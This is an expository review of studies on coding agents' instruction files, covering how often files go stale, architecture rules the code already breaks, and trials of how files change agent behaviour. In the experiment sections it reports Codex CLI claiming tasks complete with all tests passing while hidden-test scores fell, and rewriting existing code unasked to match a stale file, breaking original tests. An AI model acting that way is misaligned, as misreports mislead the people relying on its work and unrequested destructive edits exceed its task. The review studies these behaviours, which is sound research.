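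Other researchers got higher figures from different data. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, counted commits to agent configuration files in public repositories. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied private repositories at 27 companies. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, used a dataset of pull requests (proposed code changes) submitted by coding agents.

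| Study | Files | Share with no later edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md in popular repositories | 20% |
| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files | 24% |
| Zarzycki | CLAUDE.md in popular repositories | 32% |
| Ghimire and Damian | Instruction files in engineered projects | 38% |
| Shanto and colleagues | 448 instruction files | 40%, counting files with one recorded change |
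| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files, late 2025 | 50% |
| Madatha | 6,145 agent configuration files | 58% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of all kinds | 74% |

The two highest figures cover more than instruction files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues included stored commands and definitions of specialised agents, while Madatha counted everything in the `.claude` folder. Shanto and colleagues' figure may be too high because their records exclude edits people made outside agents' pull requests.

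Age also matters, because a new file has had little time to need an edit. The median configuration file in Madatha's sample was four months old. To allow for this, Madatha compared monthly edits to configuration files with monthly edits to workflow files, which define how GitHub automatically builds and tests a project. Configuration files received a median of 0.4 commits per month and workflow files 0.6, a much smaller gap than in the raw counts. The drop from 50% in Mohsenimofidi and colleagues' sample to 20% in Zarzycki's may also reflect older files, although the two teams selected projects differently.

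Dos Santos and colleagues tested for the problem only by counting commits, without checking whether a command had generated the file, although their name for it suggests that developers generate these files and then neglect them. In Zarzycki's larger collection, developers had edited 82.4% of instruction sets that showed signs of a generator and 81.7% of the others, so generated files were no more likely to stay untouched, at least in popular repositories.

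A file can stay accurate without being edited. If the web shop's AGENTS.md contained only "Run the tests with `npm test`" and a rule against committing directly to the main branch, it could remain correct through thousands of commits. Shanto and colleagues also warn that infrequent modification does not necessarily mean outdated content. Frequent edits don't guarantee accuracy either, since a developer could add a line to the shop's file every week and never notice that `src/api/` was gone.

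Gholinejad compared the share of unresolved paths in each file with the number of commits to the repository since the file's last edit. The median file had gone 229 commits without an edit. Files with more commits since their last edit did not tend to have a larger share of unresolved paths, as they would if files became steadily less accurate as the code around them changed. The rank correlation was −0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. When Gholinejad grouped the files by repository, it was 0.03.

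Paths may still go stale despite this result. The measure includes false alarms, such as branch names, and these do not increase as the code changes. Two further reasons may be that, in Ghimire and Damian's timing results, more than half of the real errors were there from the start and many of the others appeared soon after someone wrote the claim. The number of commits is also a crude measure of relevant change, because thousands of commits can leave every folder where it was. A file's last edit date is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the file says.

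### What these checks leave out

All three studies that checked names and paths used public repositories, so their error rates may not apply to private code. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied private repositories, but recorded whether files changed, not whether the contents were correct. A company may have stricter reviews than an open-source project, or fewer outside readers to notice a mistake, but none of these studies measured either effect.

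The checks also cover only part of each file. In the web shop, the commit made three lines stale:

- *Line 1* says that request handlers live in `src/api/`. A path check would detect the missing folder.
- *Line 3* says to log with `console.log`. A path check would ignore it, but a search for code names might notice that `console.log` no longer appears in the source.
- *Line 6* says that middleware checks permissions on every request. It names no file, folder or function, so neither kind of check would detect the error.

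Line 6 is also the one that could lead an agent to expose customers' addresses. The code breaks the import ban in line 4, but a path check would not catch this because both folders named in the line exist.

A path can exist while the statement about it is false. If the shop kept `src/api/` but used it for generated documentation, Ghimire and Damian's program would still mark the path in line 1 as found. The estimate of 2.2% therefore measures only how often named paths do not exist. Descriptions of what the code does could be wrong more or less often.

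Counting wrong paths does not show what agents do with them. An agent sent to the missing `src/api/` might search for the handlers and lose only a little time, or it might recreate the folder. Gholinejad notes that the snapshot gives no evidence that unresolved references mislead agents or cause defects. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines that question through experiments on three real stale paths. Its GitHub search was meant to find cases, not count them.

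## Architecture rules that the code already breaks

To test line 4 of the web shop's file, "Never import from `src/payments/` in `src/catalog/`", a program has to read the import statements in the catalogue's code as well as check the paths. Ghimire and Damian tested 184 dependency rules from public projects this way and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rules were written.

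That is about eight times the share of wrong paths, but rules are easier to break. A single import in any of several hundred files can break a rule, while a path claim is wrong only if one particular file or folder is missing.

### The architecture a team intends and the one it has built

A system's architecture is its division into parts and the connections between them. Teams restrict those connections so they can change one part without disturbing others. If an online shop's catalogue never uses the payments module, changing the payment provider should not break the product pages.

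A statement about architecture can describe the existing system or prescribe a design. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) drew this distinction for architectural styles, which can record how developers have arranged a system's parts or limit how they may arrange them. Ghimire and Damian observe that instruction files mix both kinds of statement in one list.

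Researchers have long had methods for comparing an intended design with the code. *Software Reflexion Models*, by Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, starts from the box-and-arrow sketches that engineers draw of their systems, and describes these sketches as almost always inaccurate. Its method needs the intended architecture, facts extracted from the code, and a mapping between the two. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) still lists these three as the ingredients of a typical check.

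The comparison reports a *divergence* when the code has a connection that is missing from the sketch, and an *absence* when the sketch has a connection that is missing from the code. UBC's *reflexion graph*, a help page for the tool, gives the example of two unexpected calls between the modules CodeGen and SymTab. An import that breaks a rule in an instruction file is a divergence in this sense.

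When code diverges from its design, either one may be what needs to change. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study by Buckley and colleagues in which teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later. The architects often changed the architectural model instead of the code.

### From sentences to testable rules

Ghimire and Damian searched their collection of instruction files for sentences with restriction words such as "never" or "only" near phrases such as "import" or "depend on". They also kept statements about layers and mentions of tools that check imports. Most of these sentences were not dependency rules. About half of the real rules were too vague to test, for example because they named parts of the system that did not match any folder.

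| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Sentences found by the search | 1,645 in 875 projects |
| Sentences that state a dependency rule | 357 |
| Sentences that a program can check | 176 |
| Rules after splitting sentences and removing duplicates | 184 in 115 projects |

Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the sentences and translated each checkable rule into a structured form, using the project's list of folders. Ghimire then compared every structured rule with the original sentence and the repository. Of the 184 rules, 126 restrict imports between parts of the project and 58 restrict the use of an outside library.

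For line 4 of the shop's file, the structured form would list `src/catalog/` as the folder the rule covers and `src/payments/` as the forbidden target, with no exceptions. An ordinary program, with no language model, then reads the import statements in every file under `src/catalog/` and works out which folder or library each one refers to. It traces the import of the rounding function to `src/payments/` and flags the rule as broken.

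The program skipped tests, examples, scripts and copied third-party code, because teams usually write these rules for production code. It also skipped imports that only bring in type definitions. It checked each rule at the commit that introduced it and again at the project's last commit before the dataset's scan in early 2026.

### How many rules were broken from the start

| Result of the automatic test | Rules |
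|---|---|
| Held when written and in early 2026 | 129 |
| Broken when written | 51 |
| Held when written, broken by early 2026 | 4 |

Ghimire reviewed all 51 rules that the program flagged as broken when written and confirmed 33, again starting from labels proposed by a language model. In 15 of the other 18, the structured form did not match the sentence or left out a stated exception, and in two the program had traced an import to the wrong place. Without this review, the reported share would have been 28%.

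An outside reviewer accepted 49 of Ghimire's 51 labels. The reviewer could see those labels, so two people labeling independently might have agreed less often.

The 18% is probably an underestimate because the program also missed violations. Human review of 40 rules that it had marked intact found a missed violation in five. If the same proportion applied to all 129 rules marked intact, about 16 more would be broken. The total would then be about 27%, assuming those violations were also there from the start. The sample is small, so the number of additional broken rules could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 34.

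The program misses some violations because Java and C# packages do not always match folder names, and custom build settings can hide where an import leads. It also does not look for connections that code makes only at runtime.

The estimate applies only to rules explicit enough to test. Ghimire and Damian did not measure how many rules their search missed, such as those expressed only in a diagram. Vague or unusually worded rules could be broken more often or less often than these 184.

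### Older code and unfinished migrations

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were in the code before the project had any instruction file. The code therefore violated most of these rules the whole time they were in the file. Teams rarely fixed the code afterwards. Of the 51 rules flagged as broken when written, 50 were still flagged in early 2026.

The code's age also makes it unlikely that most of these rules responded to agents' mistakes. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey in which developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct AI errors. Here the offending code usually came first. Commits with no visible sign of an agent introduced 24 of the 33 rules, so agents inventing rules is not the main explanation either.

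Many of the broken rules seem to be target rules. Existing code broke 24% of the rules about outside libraries from the start, compared with 15% of those about the project's own parts, and several of the library rules describe a move away from a library. The paper's examples show how differently such moves can go:

| Rule, shortened | Offending imports when written | In early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
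| Do not import MUI; the team is removing it | 132 | 74 |
| `hopsworks_common` must not import `hsfs` or `hsml` | 127 | 124 |
| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| `pwndbg/dbg_mod/` never imports `aglib` | 30 | 31 |
| Never fall back to `serde_json`; use Norito | 24 | 24 |
| Do not depend on `pkg/og/`, which is being phased out | 21 | 21 |

Two of these rules explicitly mention a migration. Only the MUI count fell much, and the count for `pkg/og/` did not change. Labelling a rule as a goal shows an agent how to interpret it, but someone still has to migrate the code.

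### What an agent sees in two real projects

MUI, short for Material UI, is a library of ready-made buttons, menus and other interface parts. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a settings dialog to the project that is removing MUI. The agent's input includes the ban, but the existing dialogs it opens for guidance import MUI. The agent can tell from the rule's wording that the old dialogs use MUI because the team has not converted them yet, so it can learn from their layout and behaviour while building the new dialog without MUI.

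The number of imports that broke this rule fell by 58, or 44%, while the rule was in the file. The study does not show whether the rule helped, because the team had already decided to remove the library.

The ban on `encoding/json` gives an agent less to work with. This package is part of Go's standard library and converts data to and from JSON, a common text format. An agent asked to read a JSON response finds a ban in its instructions and 107 counterexamples in the code. Those imports could mean several things:

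| Possible explanation for the 107 imports | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The team wants to stop using the package but has not converted old code | Avoid the package in new code |
| The team has abandoned the rule | Follow the existing code and suggest deleting the rule |
| The importing files fall under an exception | Leave those files alone and avoid the package elsewhere |

When a rule describes a goal the code hasn't met but isn't labeled as a goal, nothing in the instruction or the code explains why they disagree. Ghimire and Damian point out that a new employee in this position would ask a colleague. An agent may choose one interpretation and carry on.

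Ghimire and Damian do not name the project, but a nearly identical ban appears in an AGENTS.md file from new-api, a Go program that connects to many AI providers. Agents must use the project's own functions in `common/json.go`, for consistency and to allow a switch to a faster library later. The file does not mention whether existing code complies. Another copy of new-api's AGENTS.md keeps the ban but omits the reason, so an agent has even less evidence of what the team intends.

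Both copies also allow code to use type definitions from `encoding/json`. Go has no separate import for types, so a file that uses this exception has the same import line as one that breaks the rule. If the study's example came from new-api, some of the 107 imports may be legitimate, and an agent would have to check how each file uses the package to tell which.

It is unclear whether agents usually follow the written rule or the existing code when a rule has this many counterexamples. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) says agents break written rules partly because they copy common local code patterns, but illustrates this with exploratory conversations with an agent, not a controlled test. Xu and Wu found the opposite tendency for coding conventions, where agents usually followed the instruction file.

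If agents treat the JSON ban as they treated those conventions, they will avoid the package in new code, which is the right result if the ban is a goal. Under Xu and Wu's precedence sentence, agents should follow existing code, so an agent could instead add a 108th import, although it should also report the mismatch. Ghimire and Damian propose controlled experiments on this situation as future work.

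### Whether agents' commits break more rules

Most of the offending imports were old, but agents could still be adding new ones. To find out, Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 commits from 96 projects. Each commit changed at least one file covered by a dependency rule after that rule was written, so it could have broken the rule. They did not count commits that only moved an offending import.

They classed 1,728 of these commits as agent-assisted based on a visible sign of a coding agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, an agent's account or a branch named after an agent. The program flagged 30 of the 7,480 commits as adding a violation, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Reviewers also checked 100 unflagged commits and found no violations.

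| | Agent-assisted | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that could have broken a rule | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Confirmed to add a violation | 5 | 9 |
| Share | 0.29% | 0.16% |

New violations were rare in both groups. Those in the agent-assisted group included importing a graphics toolkit into a layer meant to stay independent of it and importing an interface library directly instead of through the project's wrapper.

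The agent-assisted rate was about 1.8 times the other rate, but this ratio would be inflated if agents did more of their work in projects where violations were common anyway. Ghimire and Damian therefore compared the two groups within each project and combined the results into an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that an agent-assisted commit adds a violation divided by the odds for other commits. A value of 1 means no difference.

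The odds ratio was 2.6, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2. The data are compatible with agent-assisted commits being somewhat less likely to break rules, equally likely, or about ten times as likely. Only eight of the 51 projects with both kinds of commit had any confirmed violation, so a single project can shift the result considerably. Leaving out one project at a time gave odds ratios from 1.9 to 5.4.

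Repairs show the same pattern. Of 29 commits that removed offending imports, two were agent-assisted, but we would expect about seven if agent-assisted and other commits removed them at the same rate. The difference may reflect the tasks people gave to agents, since a developer who plans a migration might do that work personally.

Agents can also leave no visible trace, which puts some of their work in the comparison group. Reviewers checked 53 commits from that group and found signs of an agent in three. Such mistakes make the two groups look more alike than they are.

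Ghimire and Damian estimate that a study would need about 54,000 such commits, or roughly 100 confirmed violations, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-fold difference. That is about seven times their sample. Their calculation treats commits as independent, but commits from the same project tend to be alike, so the number needed is probably higher.

Even a much larger comparison of this kind would not show whether old violations encourage agents to add new ones, because it pools rules that the code followed with rules that it already broke. To test for that effect, researchers would need to compare those two groups of rules, or give agents the same task in two versions of a project that differ only in whether old code follows the rule.

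### What counts as drift

All 33 rules are cases of drift if drift means any disagreement between an instruction file and the code. In most of them, though, the file and the code never agreed, so they did not drift in the everyday sense of gradually moving apart. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) uses the everyday sense when it says that design documents and source code often "drift" apart over time.

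Perry and Wolf define *architectural drift* differently again, as insensitivity to the architecture, which makes its form less clear and later violations easier. They call violations of an architecture *erosion* and compare them to removing load-bearing walls. An import that breaks a dependency rule is closer to erosion.

It is erosion only if the code broke the design after the team adopted it. The shop's developers might have agreed years ago to keep payments out of the catalogue, broken that agreement, and only recently written it down in AGENTS.md. The offending import would then be older than the file but newer than the design. Ghimire and Damian dated the rules by their appearance in instruction files, so their results cannot distinguish this case from one in which the team had just set a new goal.

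The short study period also skews the results toward errors present from the start, because it left little time for anyone to break a rule that initially held. Four rules were broken later, and such cases could make up a larger share of the total over several years.

A tool that looks only for new violations would report nothing about the `encoding/json` rule if the same 107 imports stayed in place. Ghimire and Damian therefore recommend checking rules when someone writes or edits them, and providing a way to record known exceptions and unfinished migrations.

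## How far instruction files change what agents do

A false line in an instruction file does harm only if agents act on it. In trials with ordinary files, which nobody had made false on purpose, adding a file barely changed how many tasks agents completed. It had more effect on how they worked, because agents usually ran the tools a file named and often adopted its conventions.

### Tasks solved with and without a file

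The largest trial, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from GitHub issues in 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one with its own setup command.

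The other 138 tasks came from CTXBENCH, a new benchmark covering 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. Each combination attempted these tasks with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all its tests.

| Tasks | File | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
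| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5 points | +20% |
| CTXBENCH | Generated | −2 points | +23% |
| CTXBENCH | Developers' | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The cost figures are averages across the four combinations. With the developers' files, the cost increase ranged from about 6% for GPT-5.1 Mini to 42% for GPT-5.2.

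*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller trial with newer models. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects. The agent had no instruction file in one condition, the whole AGENTS.md in its input in another, and a folder of project notes it could open when needed in the third. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times per condition, which gave 288 usable runs.

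| Condition | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the input | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri used an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole range of plausible differences lies within a chosen margin. An ordinary significance test cannot show that a file has no effect, because a small study can easily miss a real one. The differences stayed within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

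Those bounds are less reassuring than they look because, on most tasks, agents either always passed or always failed, whatever the condition, so there was little variation to analyze. In Khatri's simulations, the design had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% probability would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined runs that failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents had lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project. In one case, the agent built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug that an accurate instruction file would not have prevented.

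An average close to zero can also hide a large effect on one agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents with the same rules file. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell by a third, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. These reports didn't reveal the problem because the tests Codex had written for itself did pass.

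### Why the cost results disagree

Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files raised the cost of running agents by about a fifth. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found savings instead in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md, and measured time and tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

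| Median per task | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Lulla and colleagues report savings in time and in what the model wrote, while Gloaguen and colleagues' cost also includes what the model read. Agents read far more than they write; median input was about 40 times median output in the runs without an instruction file. Because the harness sends the accumulated input back to the model at every step, a few extra steps can raise the cost even if the model writes less.

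The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues limited changes to 100 lines and five files, and chose repositories whose AGENTS.md described the project, its architecture and its conventions. The original changes in CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines, and the largest was almost 2,000.

These differences do not fully explain the conflicting results. With the developers' files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens, which OpenAI counts as output, on CTXBENCH tasks. Lulla and colleagues found that a closely related model in the same agent produced less output with instruction files. Neither team ran the other's tasks, so it is unclear whether the tasks, the files or the model version caused the difference.

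Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 of the agent's changes to make sure it had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the changes were correct, so some of the time saved could reflect less thorough work. In Gloaguen and colleagues' trial, agents with an instruction file ran more tests and searched and read more of the repository, which helps explain the higher cost.

Khatri also suggests that studies of different agents can reach different results because a task of middling difficulty for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another. Six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one of them. But this could explain only a conflict over success rates, which Lulla and colleagues did not measure. Khatri also describes Gloaguen and colleagues' trial as a study of Claude models, but three of its four combinations used other models.

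### Overviews and named tools

Codebase overviews in instruction files did not seem to help agents find the relevant code. Gloaguen and colleagues found overviews in eight of the 12 developer-written files and most of the generated ones. In their logs, however, agents with an instruction file did not take meaningfully fewer steps to reach a file that the original fix had changed. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer, partly because it ran commands to find and reread the instruction file, which was already in its input.

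Naming a tool in the instruction file had a much clearer effect. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. These comparisons exaggerate the file's influence somewhat, since a project that uses `uv` is also more likely to mention it. But agents also used such tools more when they had a file than when they did the same tasks without one.

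A warning can have a similar effect. One of Khatri's three projects, the compiler opshin, has an AGENTS.md file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With it, Claude Code averaged 2.44 runs and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern after the main analysis, in only a handful of tasks, and saw no such time saving for Codex. If the pattern is real, Claude Code might keep running the suite less often even after someone made it fast, until someone also deleted the warning.

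### Conventions and general advice

Agents also adopt written conventions that no existing code follows. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol on projects with six endpoints, the addresses at which a program answers requests. All six endpoints used a different convention from the one the researchers wanted for new code. The conventions covered how to write IDs and package responses.

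| Guidance given to the agent | Runs that adopted the wanted convention |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |

In a separate experiment, agents followed the rule in all 60 runs where it was in the task description and all 60 where it was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Written rules worked better than examples, which fits the idea that agents favour the file partly because it is explicit.

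These were target rules, so the agents were right to follow them. The experiment also suggests that an agent would obey the ban on `encoding/json`, although the experiment had only six counterexamples, a much weaker test than the 107 in that project.

The effects of general advice, such as "handle edge cases", seem to depend less on its content. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 bug-fixing tasks that it had solved once or twice in three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% of them with no rules, and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set of rules or rule files picked at random from GitHub. Rules for the wrong field, such as advice on the React interface library for a Python task, did about as well as rules for the right one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having instructions makes the agent more careful, largely regardless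 of what they contain.

The evidence for any gain is weak. None of the seven sets of rules, taken individually, differed significantly from no rules. Zhang and colleagues point out that all seven scored above the baseline, but they compared all seven with the same baseline run. In another experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, and most of the gain disappears when measured against that figure.

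They also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18 and reran 35 tasks. Three rules, all prohibitions, seemed to help, and four, all positive instructions, seemed to hurt. A rule counted as helping or hurting if removing it changed the success rate by more than 5 points, or just two of the 35 tasks. With a threshold of 7 points, the contrast between prohibitions and positive instructions is no longer statistically significant. Removing the rule against refactoring unrelated code had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by 20 points.

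Zhang and colleagues concentrated on rules that could apply to any project and set aside project-specific ones, which made up 64.9% of the rules they collected. This is the study's main limitation for understanding drift. A React rule does little harm in a Python project because the agent has nothing to apply it to, but an agent can act on a stale rule about the project's own logging.

### How adherence changes during a session

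Following a rule once is easier than following it throughout a long task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) studied this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, using an arbitrary rule that a program can check. The instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment appeared in 67.7% of functions with the file in the standard set-up, whereas Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in none of 524 functions without the file.

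Neither the file's length, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference. McMillan also loaded a second file that banned comments inside functions. Adherence was 64.1% with that contradictory rule and 63.7% without it. If other rules behave the same way, a correct line in AGENTS.md may not cancel a stale one in CLAUDE.md.

The task mattered more. Adherence was 84.4% when the agent built a single button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, which involved about 17 functions. Across tasks, each further function lowered the odds of adherence by an average of 5.6%. Suppose the agent starts with an 80% chance of following the rule, or odds of 4 to 1. Ten functions later, the odds would be:

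`4 × 0.944^10 ≈ 2.25`

That corresponds to a chance of about 69%. The real decline was less regular, steep when the agent built an analytics page and absent on average when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and had not planned to test for it.

In sessions where the agent omitted the comment, it typically first did so at the fourth function, then included the comment in 55% of the functions that followed. If agents follow a stale convention this inconsistently, a single commit may contain both the old style and the new.

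### Instructions and real commits

The closest non-experimental evidence comes from *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), a study of 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories. The researchers matched each commit to the version of the instruction file in force at the time, then turned individual instructions into scripts that could check the changed files.

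A language model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of test cases for each instruction. The researchers accepted a script only if it passed at least two of these tests and largely agreed with another script. Many instructions were excluded, such as an order to run the linter, which leaves no trace in the finished code.

| Stage | Instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidates extracted from the files | 14,902 |
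| Explicit, actionable and checkable from the changed files | 6,552 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

Agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some but not all. This split is partly due to small counts, because half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and about a quarter had only one, which rules out a mixed result. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% in either all or none of them.

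Errors in the scripts could produce the same pattern. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 71.3% implemented their instruction correctly. A common mistake was treating an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which made the script report a violation almost every time. Other scripts reported success whenever they found nothing relevant to check. The first mistake can make it look as though agents never followed an instruction, and the second as though they always did.

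The scripts also checked whole files, not just the lines a commit changed, so they could count earlier violations against an agent. This is most likely with target rules. Voria and colleagues did not check whether the instructions were still current, so the 37.3% may include rules the project had abandoned.

A match also doesn't show that the file caused the behaviour. An agent may pick up a project's naming style from the surrounding code, even without the instruction. The study therefore shows how often agents' commits agree with the files, which is weaker evidence of influence than the trials with and without a rule.

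Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for a longer-term effect on code quality in 509 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents, comparing changes after adoption with those in matched control projects. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool used, cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in those with no committed AI configuration and by 27% in those with some. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

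This is an association, and the configuration may not have caused the difference. Teams that commit such files may also review code more carefully or use better models. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in this group had committed any configuration before the month they adopted agents, so some may have added it in response to quality problems, which could make the true benefit larger than the measured one.

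The gap between the two complexity estimates could also easily be due to chance. It is 0.19 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the estimates are treated as independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recorded only whether configuration existed, so a project with an outdated file counted the same as one with an accurate file.

### What this implies for false lines

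None of these studies varied whether the file was true, so any conclusion about drift drawn from them is an inference. Other experiments have tested deliberately false files.

A stale overview, such as line 1 of the web shop's file, probably does little harm when an agent is looking for existing code, since agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' trial found the right files about as quickly without an instruction file. The risk is greater when the agent creates a new file, because it may follow the overview without searching first.

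Agents are more likely to act on a stale command. If the command no longer exists, the agent gets an error and has a reason to look for another. But if the shop moved some of its tests to a second command and left `npm test` working, an agent that relied on line 2 would run only part of the suite, see it pass and have no reason to suspect that it had missed any tests.

A stale convention causes no error. An agent that reads line 3 will probably use `console.log` in at least some of the functions it writes, and that code will run.

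This harm could be larger than the small effect on task success suggests. An accurate line may add nothing because the agent would have learned the same thing from the code, but a false version of that line could still mislead it. The trials also judged success mainly by tests, and the shop's tests would not catch the missing permission check that line 6 could cause. None of these studies measured how often agents leave out a step because they read in the file that another part of the system handles it.

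## Experiments in which the file and the code disagree

Several research teams have deliberately given agents false instructions. In one test of coding conventions, agents followed a stale instruction file in 90.1% of their choices, even though all the existing code did the opposite. Adding one sentence to the user-level file reversed this result. False statements did less damage in some other experiments, mainly where the task let agents discover the problem.

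### Forty projects with stale files

Xu and Wu created 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight modules of working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Building the feature required four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as whether to report progress with `print` or a logging module. The choices came from a set of 16, which also included how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration.

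In each project, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified the other. Each kind of choice was tested in both directions. For example, some files specified `print` where the code used logging, and others specified the reverse. A model that always used logging would therefore match the file about half the time. The feature requests described the required behaviour without mentioning conventions.

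Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice without the precedence sentence and twice with it:

`40 projects × 2 agents × 2 conditions × 2 attempts = 320 runs`

The precedence sentence, in the user-level file, told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

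A script classified each choice as matching the file, the code or neither. Claude Opus 5.5 read the final replies, without knowing which condition they came from, and recorded whether the agent had named a conflict. After each run, Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests and ran them along with new tests for the feature, so an agent could not pass by changing the tests.

### What agents did without the precedence sentence

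Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices matched the stale file and 30 matched the code. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%.

Claude Code named the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of the choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and said that their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". It had read the code correctly but concluded that the code needed to change, possibly because it took the file's outdated lines as rules the code should be changed to follow.

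Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two replies. In 60 of its 80 runs, it followed AGENTS.md without mentioning any disagreement. In the other 20, it rewrote existing code to match the file. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine files.

The original tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. In the kanbanlite project, for example, `model.py` defined `Column` as an enumeration, a type with a fixed list of permitted values. AGENTS.md specified string constants, so Codex CLI replaced the enumeration, and the original tests could no longer import `Column`.

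The experiment does not show why only Codex CLI rewrote code. The agents differed in model, harness and permissions. Codex CLI had full access to the machine, while Claude Code could run only Python and test commands. That restriction probably doesn't explain why Claude Code didn't rewrite code, because it could still edit any file in the project.

Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. In the other two, money and configuration, Claude Code followed it less than half the time. Each kind appeared in 11 or 12 projects, so Claude Code made 22 or 24 choices of each kind in this condition. Money and configuration must therefore account for at least 24 of the 49 choices in which it did not follow the file.

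Xu and Wu do not explain these exceptions. They may occur because such conventions affect whether new code works with old code. A program can use `print` in one module and logging in another without failing, but if one module stores prices in cents and another reads them as dollars, the totals will be wrong. Xu and Wu report no similar exception for Codex CLI.

### The effect of the precedence sentence

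In one project, CLAUDE.md specified `print`, but the code used logging. Without the precedence sentence, Claude Code wrote the new feature with `print` and reported that the existing code used logging. With the sentence, it used logging and listed the conflicts it found.

The results across all projects were similar:

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
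|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

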